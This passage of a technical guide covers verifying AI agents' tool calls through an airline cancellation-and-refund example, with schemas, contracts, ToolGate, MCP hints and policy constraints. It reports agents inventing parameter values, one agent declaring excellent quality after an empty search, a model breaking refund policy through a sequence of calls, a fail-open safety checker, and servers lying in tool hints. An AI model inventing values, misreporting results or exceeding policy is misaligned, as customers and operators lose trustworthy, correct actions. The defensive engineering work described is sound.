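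The four rules don't require the refund to wait for step 5, but waiting prevents the agent from issuing a refund if the cancellation times out and the record still shows an active booking. The agent takes the refund amount from step 1 rather than step 5 in case the booking system resets the amount during cancellation.

### Where each argument comes from

The source column lets software flag a suspect value without knowing the correct one. *SAP* (2026), a method for generating training conversations, uses similar labels. Its prompt has the model tag each argument as coming from the initial state, an earlier tool result, an earlier user message or the model itself. For a tool result, the tag also gives the turn and the field. In the RES123 plan, no argument should be tagged as coming from the model itself, and R3 rules this out for the refund amount.

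Some values are unknown when the agent writes the plan. Step 1 will return the booking time, so the plan can use a reference to that result. Other values can come only from the customer. For example, the cancellation tool used by He and colleagues also requires a reason, which is not in the reservation record. The plan should mark such a value as a question to ask. In *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026), the planner must first decide whether it has enough information. If not, it asks only for what is missing and writes the steps once it has the answer.

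Models may not ask for missing parameters unless prompted to. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, cites research in which models tended to make up plausible values instead.

References also reduce copying errors. *Routine* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose software stores any very long tool result under a short key. The model writes the key as the argument, and the software substitutes the stored value before the call. This saves tokens, and small models don't have to reproduce long strings full of brackets and quotation marks, where they often make syntax errors. References help with short values too. `RES123` appears five times in the table, and storing it once in a variable prevents the plan from checking `RES123` and then cancelling `RES132` because of a copying error.

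### Schemas and constrained decoding

A tool's schema describes the arguments it accepts. In JSON Schema, a common notation for this, the `refund` tool might have:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "rid":    {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z0-9]{6}$"},
   "amount": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0}},
 "required": ["rid", "amount"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The reservation number must be six capital letters or digits, and the amount must be a number of at least zero. A schema can also list the permitted values, so if `cancel_reservation` takes a reason, the schema could allow only "change of plans", "illness" or "other". *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for testing tool calls, checks all of these rules and rejects calls with missing or undefined fields. Because step 6 holds a reference instead of a number, software has to apply the `refund` schema after substituting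 the real amount. Before that, it can check only that `amount_paid` is a numeric field.

Schemas often omit limits that the documentation states in prose. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) gives the example of Google Calendar, whose documentation limits a page of results to 250 entries but whose schema sets no maximum.

Software can reject output that breaks the schema, or it can stop the model from producing such output. The second method is constrained decoding. A language model writes one token at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would make a valid result impossible, and the model chooses from the rest. In *ChopChop* (2025), the test for text ω under a format rule Φ is:

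completable(ω, Φ) = there is some continuation ω′ for which Φ(ωω′) is true

For example, after `"rid": "RES12`, the only valid continuation is one more capital letter or digit and then a closing quotation mark. Preparing a complex schema for this process can take 1 to 5 seconds, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), but software can then reuse the prepared schema for every request.

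Otani and colleagues constrained decoding with a schema, but the schema did not stop a model from referring to a nonexistent step. Their software checked for that separately and let the model retry up to eight times.

Constrained decoding corrects only the format of a tool call. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which compares a model's tool calls with expected ones. Accuracy changed by 0.0 percentage points for the Llama and Mistral models, whose calls already had a valid format. On the same benchmark, *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) found that constrained decoding corrected misspelled argument names and prose replies where a tool call was needed. But the model still sometimes chose a permitted value that was wrong, or left out an optional value it could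 have inferred.

A schema constraint can even lead the model to invent a value. If the schema requires a reason and the customer has given none, the model can't finish the call without choosing one, and "illness" is as valid under the schema as "other". Without the constraint, the model might leave the field blank, and software would catch the omission. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) makes the general point that constraints do harm when they turn visible format failures into valid but wrong decisions. A schema for plans can reduce the risk by also accepting a marker that means "ask the customer".

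### A valid value can be false

Suppose the model writes `RES132` instead of `RES123`. The number has six characters of the right kind, so it passes the schema. If no such reservation exists, `get_reservation` will probably return an error, but `check_no_flown` might find no flown flights and return true. If the number belongs to another customer, every call could succeed.

Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, reports a failure of this kind in a simulated factory. An agent asked about defects at the bonding station searched for "BOND-1", but the station's real identifier was "S4", so the search returned nothing. The agent took the empty result to mean no defects and reported excellent quality at the station with the highest defect rate on the line. Of 72 test calls with Qwen3-32B, 31 contained invented identifiers. None did when the tools accepted only values from a list of real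 identifiers. The second setup also gave the model more information about the factory, though Chethan expects that the list alone would prevent most invented identifiers.

An airline cannot list every reservation number in a schema, but its software could list those in the customer's profile. This would exclude `RES132` but not `RES456`, which belongs to the customer but is the wrong reservation.

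One wrong parameter value can cause the rest of a task to fail. Gurram replaced one argument in the first tool call of a run with a wrong value that fitted the schema, such as Manchester for London or a date 180 days off. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of tasks that ended in error rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The baseline was high partly because the prompts did not tell the models which parameters each tool took. In pairs where the altered run had no rejected calls, the increase was 44.7 percentage points, which suggests that agents often fail to notice a wrong value when the call succeeds.

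A second model can judge whether an argument looks right, but its input may not include the source of the value. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such judges. A correct value can appear in the visible conversation, in earlier history, or in another format. It can also be a schema default, or match no text because the agent inferred it. On two benchmarks that gave the judges a shortened history, they accepted correct values 23 to 36 percentage points less often when the values were not visible.

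In another test, the researchers moved the source of the correct value out of view and left a wrong value visible. All four judges then did no better than chance and rated the visible wrong value above the correct one. The researchers fixed this by having a separate model read the full history, without seeing the proposed value, and write down what the value should be and why. With that note, the judges distinguished correct from incorrect values almost perfectly.

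The source column in the RES123 table records in advance where values come from. Software can then look up `$1.amount_paid` exactly, so a judge doesn't have to guess where 240 came from.

### How much written steps help

In 2025, researchers used two systems to test whether agents choose better actions when they have a list of steps. One of them, *Pre-Act* (Rawat, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), extends the ReAct loop by having the model write all the steps it still expects to take before each action, with reasons, ending with the final answer. After each tool result, the model summarises what it has done and revises the remaining steps. The plan is in prose, and only the next call is in JSON, so software can't check the arguments of later calls.

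The researchers compared Pre-Act with ReAct on a customer-service dataset called Almita, using GPT-4-turbo and four open models based on Llama 3.1. Pre-Act improved action recall, which reflects how often the model picks the right next action, by 70% on average. This is a mean of relative gains, and some models started very low. The average gain was about 15 percentage points. Nvidia's Nemotron 70B rose from 14.6% to 39.1%, and GPT-4-turbo from 44.3% to 54.5%. The share of GPT-4-turbo's tool calls with entirely correct parameters also rose, from 66% to 75%.

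In simulated conversations covering five kinds of request, GPT-4-turbo completed 32% of goals with ReAct and 64% with Pre-Act. A version of Llama 3.1 70B that the researchers had trained to write Pre-Act plans completed 82%. GPT-4 simulated the customer and judged the results.

In *Routine*, the model receives the steps instead of writing them. The idea comes from OpenAI's *Using reasoning for routine generation* (2024), which proposed turning help-centre articles into step-by-step instructions for a model. Each step has a number, a name, a description and usually one tool, with optional descriptions of its inputs and outputs. Branches have their own numbering so that the model can track its position in the procedure.

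Zeng and colleagues tested Routines in a human-resources agent at a company with more than 8,000 employees. The agent had 25 tools, and each request needed four to seven calls. With expert-written Routines, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 41.1% to 96.3%, and the smaller Qwen3-14B's rose from 32.6% to 83.3%. Without a Routine, more than 85% of the errors were in choosing the tool.

These figures are for single calls, and the researchers supplied the correct history before each one, so earlier mistakes could not accumulate. If errors were independent, an agent with 96.3% accuracy per call would get all six RES123 calls right about 80% of the time, and one with 83.3% accuracy would do so about a third of the time.

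The quality of the steps mattered too. GPT-4o scored 71.2% with a user's rough draft and 90.9% after a model refined the draft. Removing the tool names lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 83.3% to 71.9% but barely changed GPT-4o's. Adding a single irrelevant Routine to the prompt cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 96.3% to 76.6%, so an agent with a library of procedures needs a reliable way to pick the right one.

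The models in both studies are now old. Newer ones may need less help choosing tools, but they have no more access to a company's unwritten procedures than GPT-4o did.

### Attaching a check to each subtask

A planner can also specify how to recognise a good result. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system whose planner divides a task into a graph of subtasks, names every input and output, and writes checks for each subtask. Some checks are short Python tests, and others are instructions for a model to judge the result. A cheaper model then carries out each subtask without seeing the original request. If a result fails any check, the model tries again, up to three attempts by default. If they all fail, the planner writes a new plan.

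For step 1 of the RES123 plan, a check might require the returned record to have the number `RES123` and a booking time in the past. This would catch a lookup of the wrong reservation before the agent acts on it.

Xu and colleagues tested VeriMAP on mathematics, programming and question answering, not on tools that change customer records. With GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o-mini doing the subtasks, VeriMAP scored 40.5% on a set of hard programming tasks, against 36.5% for a ReAct agent using GPT-4.1 throughout. On olympiad mathematics, VeriMAP scored 41.2% and the ReAct agent 40.8%. With o3 in place of GPT-4.1, VeriMAP's lead in mathematics grew to 9.8 percentage points. With Claude Sonnet 4, VeriMAP scored only 64.6% on question answering, but the ReAct agent scored 84.4%.

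The checks were also unreliable on hard problems. Their false-positive rate (how often they passed a wrong result) was 2.1% on simple programming tasks but 55.4% on olympiad mathematics. A planner that can't solve a problem may also be unable to write a good test for the solution.

### Common faults

Most planning faults produce calls that run without an error. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that most of the models it tested regularly gave arguments of the wrong type and arguments with the wrong value. A schema catches only the type errors. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, also lists omitted calls, redundant calls, calls in the wrong order and confusion between similar tools, such as searching for case law with a tool that retrieves statutes. In the airline example, the main faults would show up like this:

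| Fault | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | no `check_no_flown` | every call succeeds, but R1 finds no earlier check |
| Wrong order | refund before cancellation | step 6 runs before step 5, on which it depends |
| Wrong tool among similar ones | a tool that cancels one flight instead of the whole reservation | the call succeeds, but the read-back shows an active booking |
| Invented argument | `RES132`, or a refund of 250 dollars | the value fits the schema but has no source in the conversation or an earlier result |
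| Goal narrowed | cancellation without a refund | every step succeeds, but the goal test fails |
| Goal widened | RES456 cancelled too | the goal test fails, provided it also covers what should stay the same |

The goal test can catch the last two faults only if it is correct. If the model takes "cancel and refund" to mean just "cancel", it may leave the refund out of both the plan and the test. People make similar mistakes when they prepare tests in advance. Gurram found that in 360 of 945 benchmark tasks, the stored sequence of correct calls contradicted the request the agent had received. The airline's agent can guard against misreading the request by stating the goal to the customer, including the reservation number and refund amount, and waiting for confirmation before step 4.

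## Writing preconditions and postconditions for tools

A schema can reject a refund of minus 240 dollars, but it will accept a refund of 240 dollars for a reservation that is still active. Preventing that takes a tool contract. In Python, the contracts for `cancel_reservation` and `refund` could look like this:

```
def pre_cancel(rid, tracked, session):
    r = tracked[rid]
    return (r.status == "active"
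            and r.unflown is True
            and r.age_hours <= 24
            and r.customer == session.customer)

def post_cancel(rid, result):
    return result.rid == rid and result.status == "cancelled"

def pre_refund(rid, amount, tracked, session):
    r = tracked[rid]
    return (0 < amount <= r.amount_paid
            and r.status == "cancelled"
            and r.customer == session.customer)

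def post_refund(amount, result, balance_before, balance_after):
    return (result.confirmation != ""
            and balance_after - balance_before == amount)
```

Here `tracked` is the tracked state and `session` identifies the logged-in customer. The refund must be greater than 0 and no more than the amount paid. After the call, there must be a confirmation number, and the customer's balance with the airline must have risen by exactly the refund amount. The agent's software must therefore be able to read the balance just before and just after the call.

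The value of `r.unflown` comes from `check_no_flown`. If the agent never made that call, the value is missing and `pre_cancel` returns false. This happens to enforce R1, although rules that span several calls usually belong in constraints on the whole plan.

### Four kinds of condition

The functions above mix conditions that different systems have to test:

| Condition on | `cancel_reservation` | `refund` | What can settle it |
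|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | the number has six capital letters or digits | the amount is a number above 0 | a schema |
| Tracked state | the last lookup showed RES123 as active | the amount is at most the fare in the record | the agent's software |
| Environment state | RES123 is active now | nobody else has already refunded the fare | the booking system, at the moment of the call |
| Permission | the customer owns RES123 | the agent may pay out 240 dollars without human approval | the login and access-control systems |

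A condition on tracked state checks only what was true at the last lookup, so `pre_cancel` still passes if the passenger has boarded since. Rereading the record just before the call leaves less time for such a change, but only the booking system can test the condition and cancel in a single operation. An airline that can change its tools should put the most important conditions in the booking system.

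Permission should depend on the login session and never on an argument that the model fills in. If the model supplied the customer's identity, a wrong value could make another person's reservation pass the permission check.

### Too weak, too strong or trivially true

`pre_refund` has a serious flaw, which is that the agent can refund 240 dollars twice. Each refund is within the sum paid, and the balance rises by 240 dollars each time, so both calls satisfy both conditions. The precondition is too weak. It should compare the amount with what remains to be refunded:

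```
0 < amount <= r.amount_paid - r.refunded
```

The `post_refund` test may be too strong. If the airline takes three days to credit the money, the balance will not have changed yet and the test will reject a refund that worked. It will also fail if the customer buys a seat upgrade at the same time. A better test would use the confirmation number to look up the transaction and compare its amount with the amount requested.

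A trivially true condition, such as `result is not None` for a tool that always returns something, accepts every result. Others are harder to spot. In Python, `all(r.status == "cancelled" for r in result.reservations)` is true when the list is empty, so a cancellation tool that returned no reservations would pass.

| Fault | In a precondition | In a postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | some wrong calls run | software accepts some wrong results |
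| Too strong | software blocks some legitimate calls | software rejects some correct results, and the agent may repeat a call that worked |
| Trivially true | every call runs | every result passes |

Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, give exact definitions for contracts of ordinary programs. Let V be the set of valid inputs and f the function that the program should compute. A contract is sound if, for every input s:

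- Pre(s) implies that s is in V.
- If s is in V and Pre(s) is true, then Post(s, f(s)) is true.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a precondition that is always false leaves no input to test. Richter and Wehrheim therefore also require completeness: every faulty program must break the contract on at least one input. Because it is impossible to test every faulty program, they approximate completeness with a set of deliberately faulty versions. A developer can do the same for `refund` by writing fake tools that pay twice, pay nothing or pay the wrong customer, and checking that the contract rejects each one.

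Without a precondition, a program verifier can report a bug in correct code. Richter and Wehrheim describe a function for finding the largest prime factor of a number, which its author meant only for non-prime numbers above 1. An earlier method had a model write a postcondition but no precondition, so the verifier tried the number 1 and reported a bug.

### Models as authors of conditions

An airline may have hundreds of tools, so its developers may want a model to write the contracts from the documentation. Prasetya and colleagues tested 24 models on 40 small programming tasks. Each model read a description of a program and a few examples, then wrote a Python function to check whether a given output was correct. For 19 of the tasks, it also had to write a precondition. Each model had ten attempts at each task. The researchers ran the models' conditions and their own reference conditions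 on the same tests and compared the results.

Models were generally better at preconditions than postconditions. No model solved all 40 tasks, and every model failed one task, which asked for the string with the longest run of a repeated letter. The best attempts, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrongly counted repeated digits too.

The benchmark measures weakness and strength separately:

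```
false-positive rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs
false-negative rate = correct outputs rejected / all correct outputs
```

A condition with a high false-positive rate is too weak, and one with a high false-negative rate is too strong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's postconditions had a median false-positive rate of zero. But even the best models had rates above 25% on some tasks.

Finding these faults takes a lot of tests. The researchers' hand-written tests covered every branch of the reference programs, but 32 postconditions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed them and later failed automatically generated tests. These wrong postconditions made up 9.6% of those that had passed the hand-written tests.

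These models are well out of date, and current ones would probably score higher. The tasks were also easier than tool contracts in one respect, because the correct output depended only on the input, whereas the effect of `refund` depends on records that change between calls. No model can infer from a tool's documentation that refunds take three days if the documentation omits it.

### ToolGate

Software can enforce written contracts while the agent works. The *ToolGate* system (Liu, Peng and colleagues, January 2026) does this for both the choice of tool and the use of its result. It stores the tracked state S as a set of entries (k, v, σ), each with a key, a value and a type, such as ("RES123.status", "active", text). Each tool t has a contract {Pₜ} t {Qₜ}, where the precondition Pₜ is a test on S and the postcondition Qₜ is a test on S and the tool's result r.

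When the model asks for a tool, ToolGate goes through these steps:

1. It retrieves the ten tools whose descriptions best match the request, and a small model ranks them. The ranking gives each tool a probability p_rank(t).
2. It removes the tools whose preconditions fail and rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1:

   p\*(t) = p_rank(t) · 1[S ⊨ Pₜ] / Σ p_rank(t′) · 1[S ⊨ Pₜ′]

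   The term 1[S ⊨ Pₜ] is 1 if the precondition holds in S and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over all the candidates.
3. It draws a tool from p\*, fills in the arguments and runs the tool.
4. It tests the result. The acceptance value A is 1 if (S, r) satisfies Qₜ and r is well formed, and 0 otherwise.
5. It updates the state only if the result passed:

   next S = Updateₜ(S, r) if A = 1, and S if A = 0

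Suppose the agent has confirmed that RES123 is active, unflown and 12 hours old, and three tools are in the running:

| Tool | p_rank | Precondition holds? | p\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund` | 0.5 | no, RES123 is still active | 0 |
| `cancel_reservation` | 0.3 | yes | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 |
| `get_reservation` | 0.2 | yes | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 |

The ranking put the refund first, but ToolGate can't choose it. If it picks the cancellation and the result passes, the status in S changes to "cancelled" and `refund` becomes available. The drawback of rescaling is that if only one candidate survives, its probability becomes 1 even if the ranking gave it 0.02. In the paper's pseudocode, the software tries the tools in ranked order instead of drawing one at random, but it will also try a poor match if nothing better is available.

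Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate on ToolBench, which has more than 16,000 APIs, and on three types of MCP-Universe task, which use live tool servers. The strongest baseline was ToolChain\*, which searches for a good sequence of tool calls. The table shows the percentage of tasks each method completed with GPT-5.2, and it includes versions of ToolGate without some of its checks. G1 to G3 are groups of ToolBench tasks.

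| Tasks | ToolChain\* | ToolGate | No preconditions | No postconditions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G1 | 82.8 | 85.5 | 81.2 | 75.5 | 69.2 |
| ToolBench G2 | 90.5 | 93.0 | 89.2 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| ToolBench G3 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 86.4 | 79.2 | 62.5 |
| Location navigation | 30.0 | 35.5 | 31.0 | 25.5 | 19.5 |
| Repository management | 39.4 | 45.5 | 41.5 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Financial analysis | 85.0 | 90.0 | 85.0 | 79.6 | 66.5 |

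ToolGate's lead over ToolChain\* is small, and some of the sample sizes are small too. There were only 33 repository tasks, so 45.5% against 39.4% means 15 solved tasks against 13. Model judges also compared each system's solutions with those of a ReAct agent. On G3, ToolChain\* beat the ReAct agent more often than ToolGate did with either DeepSeek V3.2 (88.8% against 81.3%) or Qwen-3-235B (83.5% against 82.3%) as the underlying model.

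The ablation, which tests the system with parts removed, shows larger differences. Averaged over the three MCP-Universe task types, success fell by 4.5 percentage points without preconditions, by 10.8 without postconditions and by 19.4 without either. One likely reason removing postconditions hurts more is that many calls that break a precondition return an error anyway, while a bad result can look like success. ToolGate's checks rejected 29.4% of tool calls on MCP-Universe, and the second most common reason was an empty result, at 6.3% of calls. Often the tool had reported success but returned an empty list.

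Rejecting empty results would have helped Chethan's factory agent, which took an empty search result to mean there were no defects. But an empty list is sometimes the right answer, for example when a customer has no other reservations, so each tool needs its own rule on whether to allow one.

### What ToolGate guarantees

Liu and colleagues say ToolGate provides "logical safety guarantees", but they define a safe step more narrowly than that phrase suggests. A step is safe if, whenever the precondition held and the result passed the test, the postcondition holds and the software made the prescribed update. A result can pass the test only if it satisfies the postcondition, and ToolGate always makes the update when a result passes, so every run is safe in this sense, whatever happens in the booking system. Their proof also covers the consistency of the tracked state, assuming the contracts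 themselves are sound.

This is still useful, because a later step can't rely on a tool result that failed its check. But a passed check shows only that the result fits the contract. If `cancel_reservation` returns the status "cancelled" and the database rolls the change back a second later, the result passes even though the customer still has a booking.

A tool's contract can differ from the actual state of the world, as one of the paper's examples shows. The tool `ListFiles` returns the contents of a directory, and its postcondition requires the result to match the directory as recorded in the tracked state. If another program has just added a file that the tracked state doesn't include, a correct listing fails the postcondition and an outdated one passes.

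Discarding a failed result is also safe only when the tool changes nothing. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first weather service returns a temperature and "sunny", but its postcondition also requires humidity, so ToolGate discards the answer and tries a second service. The condition was arguably too strong for the question, but it only led to an extra call. Now suppose `refund` pays the customer but the reply lacks a confirmation number. The result fails the postcondition, the tracked state still shows no refund, and ToolGate moves on to another tool that might pay the customer again. When a tool that changes something fails its postcondition, the system should mark the affected entries in the tracked state as unknown, whether or not the agent then aborts the plan.

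In the paper's formulas, a precondition also depends only on the state, and the pseudocode fills in the arguments after testing it, so a precondition can't compare a refund amount with the fare. Yet the paper credits preconditions with stopping invented values, such as false file identifiers, at 8.4% of calls, so the actual software presumably tests arguments too. The benchmarks measured completed tasks and didn't count harmful calls, so they provide little evidence about safety in the ordinary sense.

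### The frame problem and hidden side effects

`post_cancel` would accept a tool that cancelled RES456 along with RES123, because it checks only the reservation in the request. A full contract must also cover what a call leaves unchanged, including every other reservation, customer and fare. The difficulty of stating all this without listing it is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969. ToolGate's `ListFiles` contract handles it as STRIPS does, since its update adds the new listing to the tracked state and keeps every other entry. A planner can assume that everything else stays the same, but the booking system may still change other records.

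A frame condition makes the assumption testable by naming the only things that a call may change:

```
may_change = {"RES123.status", "RES123.cancelled_at"}

def frame_cancel(before, after):
    return changed_fields(before, after) <= may_change
```

The `<=` operator requires every changed field to be in the permitted set. Cancelling RES456 would now fail the test if `before` and `after` include RES456.

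Without a frame condition, two correct-looking contracts can miss a costly error. Take the earlier case of a `cancel_reservation` tool with an undocumented automatic refund:

| Moment | Balance | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cancellation | 0 dollars | |
| After the cancellation | 240 dollars | `post_cancel` passes, since the status is "cancelled" |
| After the refund | 480 dollars | `post_refund` passes, since 480 − 240 = 240 |

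`may_change` doesn't list the balance, so a frame condition that covered the balance would fail after the first call, before the agent paid a second refund. The goal test would also detect the double refund, but only after the agent had paid it.

Software can compare only the data it can read, and an agent usually can't copy a whole database before each call. A practical frame condition therefore covers the records that a mistake would most likely affect, such as the customer's other reservations and balance. This comparison misses some side effects, such as an email sent by the cancellation or a released seat that another passenger buys immediately. Developers can find these by running the tool on a test copy of the system or asking whoever maintains it.

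### What deployed tool interfaces declare

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a server offer tools to an agent's software. The 28 July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies an input schema for each tool and allows an output schema, but it has no separate field for a precondition on state. A requirement such as "cancel the reservation before refunding it" can go in the tool's description, where the model may read it but software can't enforce it.

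An output schema is a simple postcondition. A server that declares one must return results that match it, and the protocol recommends that clients check that they do. According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), input and output schemas may now use any keyword from the 2020 edition of JSON Schema, including conditions. A schema for `refund` could therefore require a confirmation number whenever the status is "refunded". But an output schema applies only to the result, so it can't require the amount in the result to equal the amount in the request, or compare balances before and after the call.

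Many output schemas probably express much less than the standard allows. Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output*, part of the documentation for the official Python toolkit, says that the toolkit generates the schema from a function's return type. If a function returns a whole number, the schema requires only that the result be a whole number. Servers can also fail to follow the schemas they declare. In *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a post on Apple's developer site, a developer reports that a tool in Apple's programming software declared an output schema but returned no structured result.

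MCP tools can also carry annotations, which include hints about their behaviour. Three of them bear on contracts:

| Hint | Meaning | Default | `get_reservation` | `cancel_reservation` | `refund` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | false | true | false | false |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes destroy something instead of only adding | true | not relevant | true | debatable |
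| `idempotentHint` | repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | false | true | true, if a repeat has no further effect | false |

The defaults are the most cautious values, so a client should treat a tool without hints as able to make destructive changes. The entry for `refund` is debatable. "False" is defensible because a refund only adds a payment record, but the airline may never get the money back.

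A March 2026 blog post reviewed the first year of these hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Many servers supplied none, and clients varied in how strictly they applied the cautious defaults. Clients mostly used the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation.

The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The same party writes both the tool and its hints, and the protocol doesn't check that they match, so a tool marked as read-only can still delete files. A malicious server could mark its tool as read-only to try to get the client to skip the confirmation. The client can't use the hint to tell this server from an honest one with a harmless tool, since both would send the same hint.

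The blog post distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. If a guarantee would depend on an annotation being true, the post recommends enforcing it through access control or the software that runs the tools. MCP supports one strong control of this kind by letting a server list only the tools that the caller's credentials permit, so an agent without the right to issue refunds would never receive the `refund` tool.

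### Contracts around calls to the model

An agent's software also has to check the model's output. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studies LLM call sites, the places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. Its contracts cover calls to the model instead of calls to the tool, but the two kinds overlap. When a model proposes `refund(RES123, 240)`, checking the reply is largely the same as checking the tool's precondition.

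The researchers examined 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so they needed a separate list of necessary conditions to compare the code against. One AI agent described what each call site was for, without describing its existing checks. A second derived the necessary conditions from that description and never saw the code. A third extracted the conditions the code enforced, and a fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgments on the results.

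The programs fully met 37% of the 2,699 expected conditions. They met another 39% only for some values, circumstances or paths through the code. A further 15% were missing, 5% conflicted with what the program did, and 4% came too late or in too weak a form. Postconditions did worst, with 72% not fully met. Code checked something both before and after the call at 82% of call sites, but only 5.3% of sites met their whole expected contract. Weng and colleagues think programs mostly check the form of a reply, such as whether it parses, and neglect its meaning, such as whether the model chose an available tool.

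An optional safety feature in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, illustrates a conflicting condition. The feature uses a model to check whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the code allows the call. In total, five of the code's six outcomes allow it.

The study also ranked conditions by how hard they are to break. The weakest exist only as instructions in the prompt, and stronger ones are tests in code. The strongest are conditions the model has no means of breaking, for example because it never receives the `refund` tool. Only 25% of the conditions that needed this strongest level of protection had it.

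These figures depend on a strict standard that AI agents helped to write, and other analysts might expect slightly different conditions. Most of the gaps had no security consequence that the researchers could find. Of 1,697 gaps, they judged 290 technically exploitable, and for 114 of those the missing condition would have stopped or limited the harm. They grouped the 114 into 60 underlying faults and triggered 38. Some of these faults needed no attacker. For example, in all five test runs of an agent called JARVIS, the model chose a tool that was not among the candidates, and the program accepted it. Small code changes that enforced the missing conditions stopped the original failure in all 38 cases, but some related risk remained in 15.

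## Turning a written policy into constraints on the whole plan

An agent can satisfy the contract of every tool it calls and still break the airline's policy. Suppose it cancels RES123, refunds 240 dollars and ends the conversation. Both calls meet their contracts, but the agent has broken R4 because it never read the reservation back. A contract applies only when the agent makes a call, so it can't detect a missing call.

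A sequence of calls can also break the policy even if each call would be acceptable alone. For example, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation that was ineligible for cancellation to business class and then cancelled it.

A precondition can sometimes enforce a rule about sequence, as `pre_cancel` does for R1, but each rule enforced this way needs another stored field and more code to keep that field up to date. A constraint expresses the rule directly as a condition on the whole trace.

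### Types of constraint

Most rules about tool calls fall into six types. All the examples in the last column except the confirmation rule come from He and colleagues, who wrote constraints for airline, retail and office tasks.

| Type | In the RES123 example | Another example |
|---|---|---|
| Order | R1: check for flown flights before cancelling | look up a database table's structure before changing the table |
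| Data flow | R3: the refund amount comes from the record | the reservation number in a change matches an earlier lookup |
| Amounts and counts | R2: at most 24 hours since booking | at most three gift cards per booking |
| User confirmation | the customer agrees to the cancellation and the refund amount | the customer approves new flights before the agent books them |
| Forbidden action | never refund an active reservation | never run `rm -rf`, a command that deletes whole directories |
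| Required follow-up | R4: read the reservation back after cancelling | read every file back after writing it |

The types overlap. R2 limits an amount, but it also requires the agent to look up when the booking was made and calculate its age before cancelling it.

Confirmation takes an extra step to check because the trace records tool calls, and a customer's "yes" is a message. One solution is an `ask_customer` tool that displays the proposed action and returns the customer's answer. Confirmation then becomes an order constraint that requires a "yes" for the same reservation and amount before the cancellation. The answer must come from the customer's own click or reply, because a model that fills it in could approve its own request.

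### R1 to R4 as formulas over the trace

He and colleagues write constraints in first-order logic, which can refer to individual calls and compare their arguments and results. Their notation needs only a few symbols:

| Symbol | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| ∀ c: cancel_reservation | "for every call c to cancel_reservation" |
| ∃ k: check_no_flown | "there is a call k to check_no_flown" |
| k ≺ c | "k happens before c" |
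| g.result ⇝ p.amount | "the amount in p derives from the result of g" |
| ∧ | "and" |

With `rid` for the reservation number, the four rules are:

```
R1:  ∀ c: cancel_reservation. ∃ k: check_no_flown.
       k ≺ c ∧ k.rid = c.rid ∧ k.result = true

R2:  ∀ c: cancel_reservation.
     ∃ g: get_reservation. ∃ h: hours_difference.
       g ≺ h ∧ h ≺ c ∧ g.rid = c.rid
       ∧ h.from = g.result.booked_at ∧ h.to = NOW
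       ∧ h.result ≤ 24

R3:  ∀ p: refund. ∃ g: get_reservation.
       g.rid = p.rid ∧ g.result ⇝ p.amount

R4:  ∀ c: cancel_reservation. ∃ g: get_reservation.
       c ≺ g ∧ g.rid = c.rid
```

In words:

- **R1.** For every cancellation, there is an earlier `check_no_flown` call on the same reservation that returned true.
- **R2.** For every cancellation, there is an earlier lookup of the same reservation, followed by a calculation from its booking time to now that gave at most 24 hours.
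- **R3.** For every refund, there is a lookup of the same reservation, and the refund amount derives from a lookup result.
- **R4.** For every cancellation, there is a later lookup of the same reservation.

R3 does not ensure that the refund amount is correct. A refund of `2 * resv.amount_paid` still derives from the record, so it satisfies the formula. When He and colleagues check a plan, they also label each value with the tool it came from, not the particular call, so an agent that looked up both RES123 and RES456 could refund the fare of RES456 for RES123. Adding the condition `p.amount = g.result.amount_paid` excludes the doubled refund and, unless the two fares are equal, the swapped one. The arrow is still useful because it rejects a plan in which the model has typed in 240 itself, even when that is the correct amount.

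### R1 and R4 in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli applied to computer programs in 1977, expresses order without naming individual calls. An LTL formula is true or false at each position in a trace. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) applies its four standard operators to agents' tool calls:

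| Operator | Meaning at a given position |
|---|---|
| X p ("next p") | p is true at the next position |
| F p ("eventually p") | p is true now or at some later position |
| G p ("globally p") | p is true now and at every later position |
| p U q ("p until q") | q is true now or later, and p is true at every position before that |

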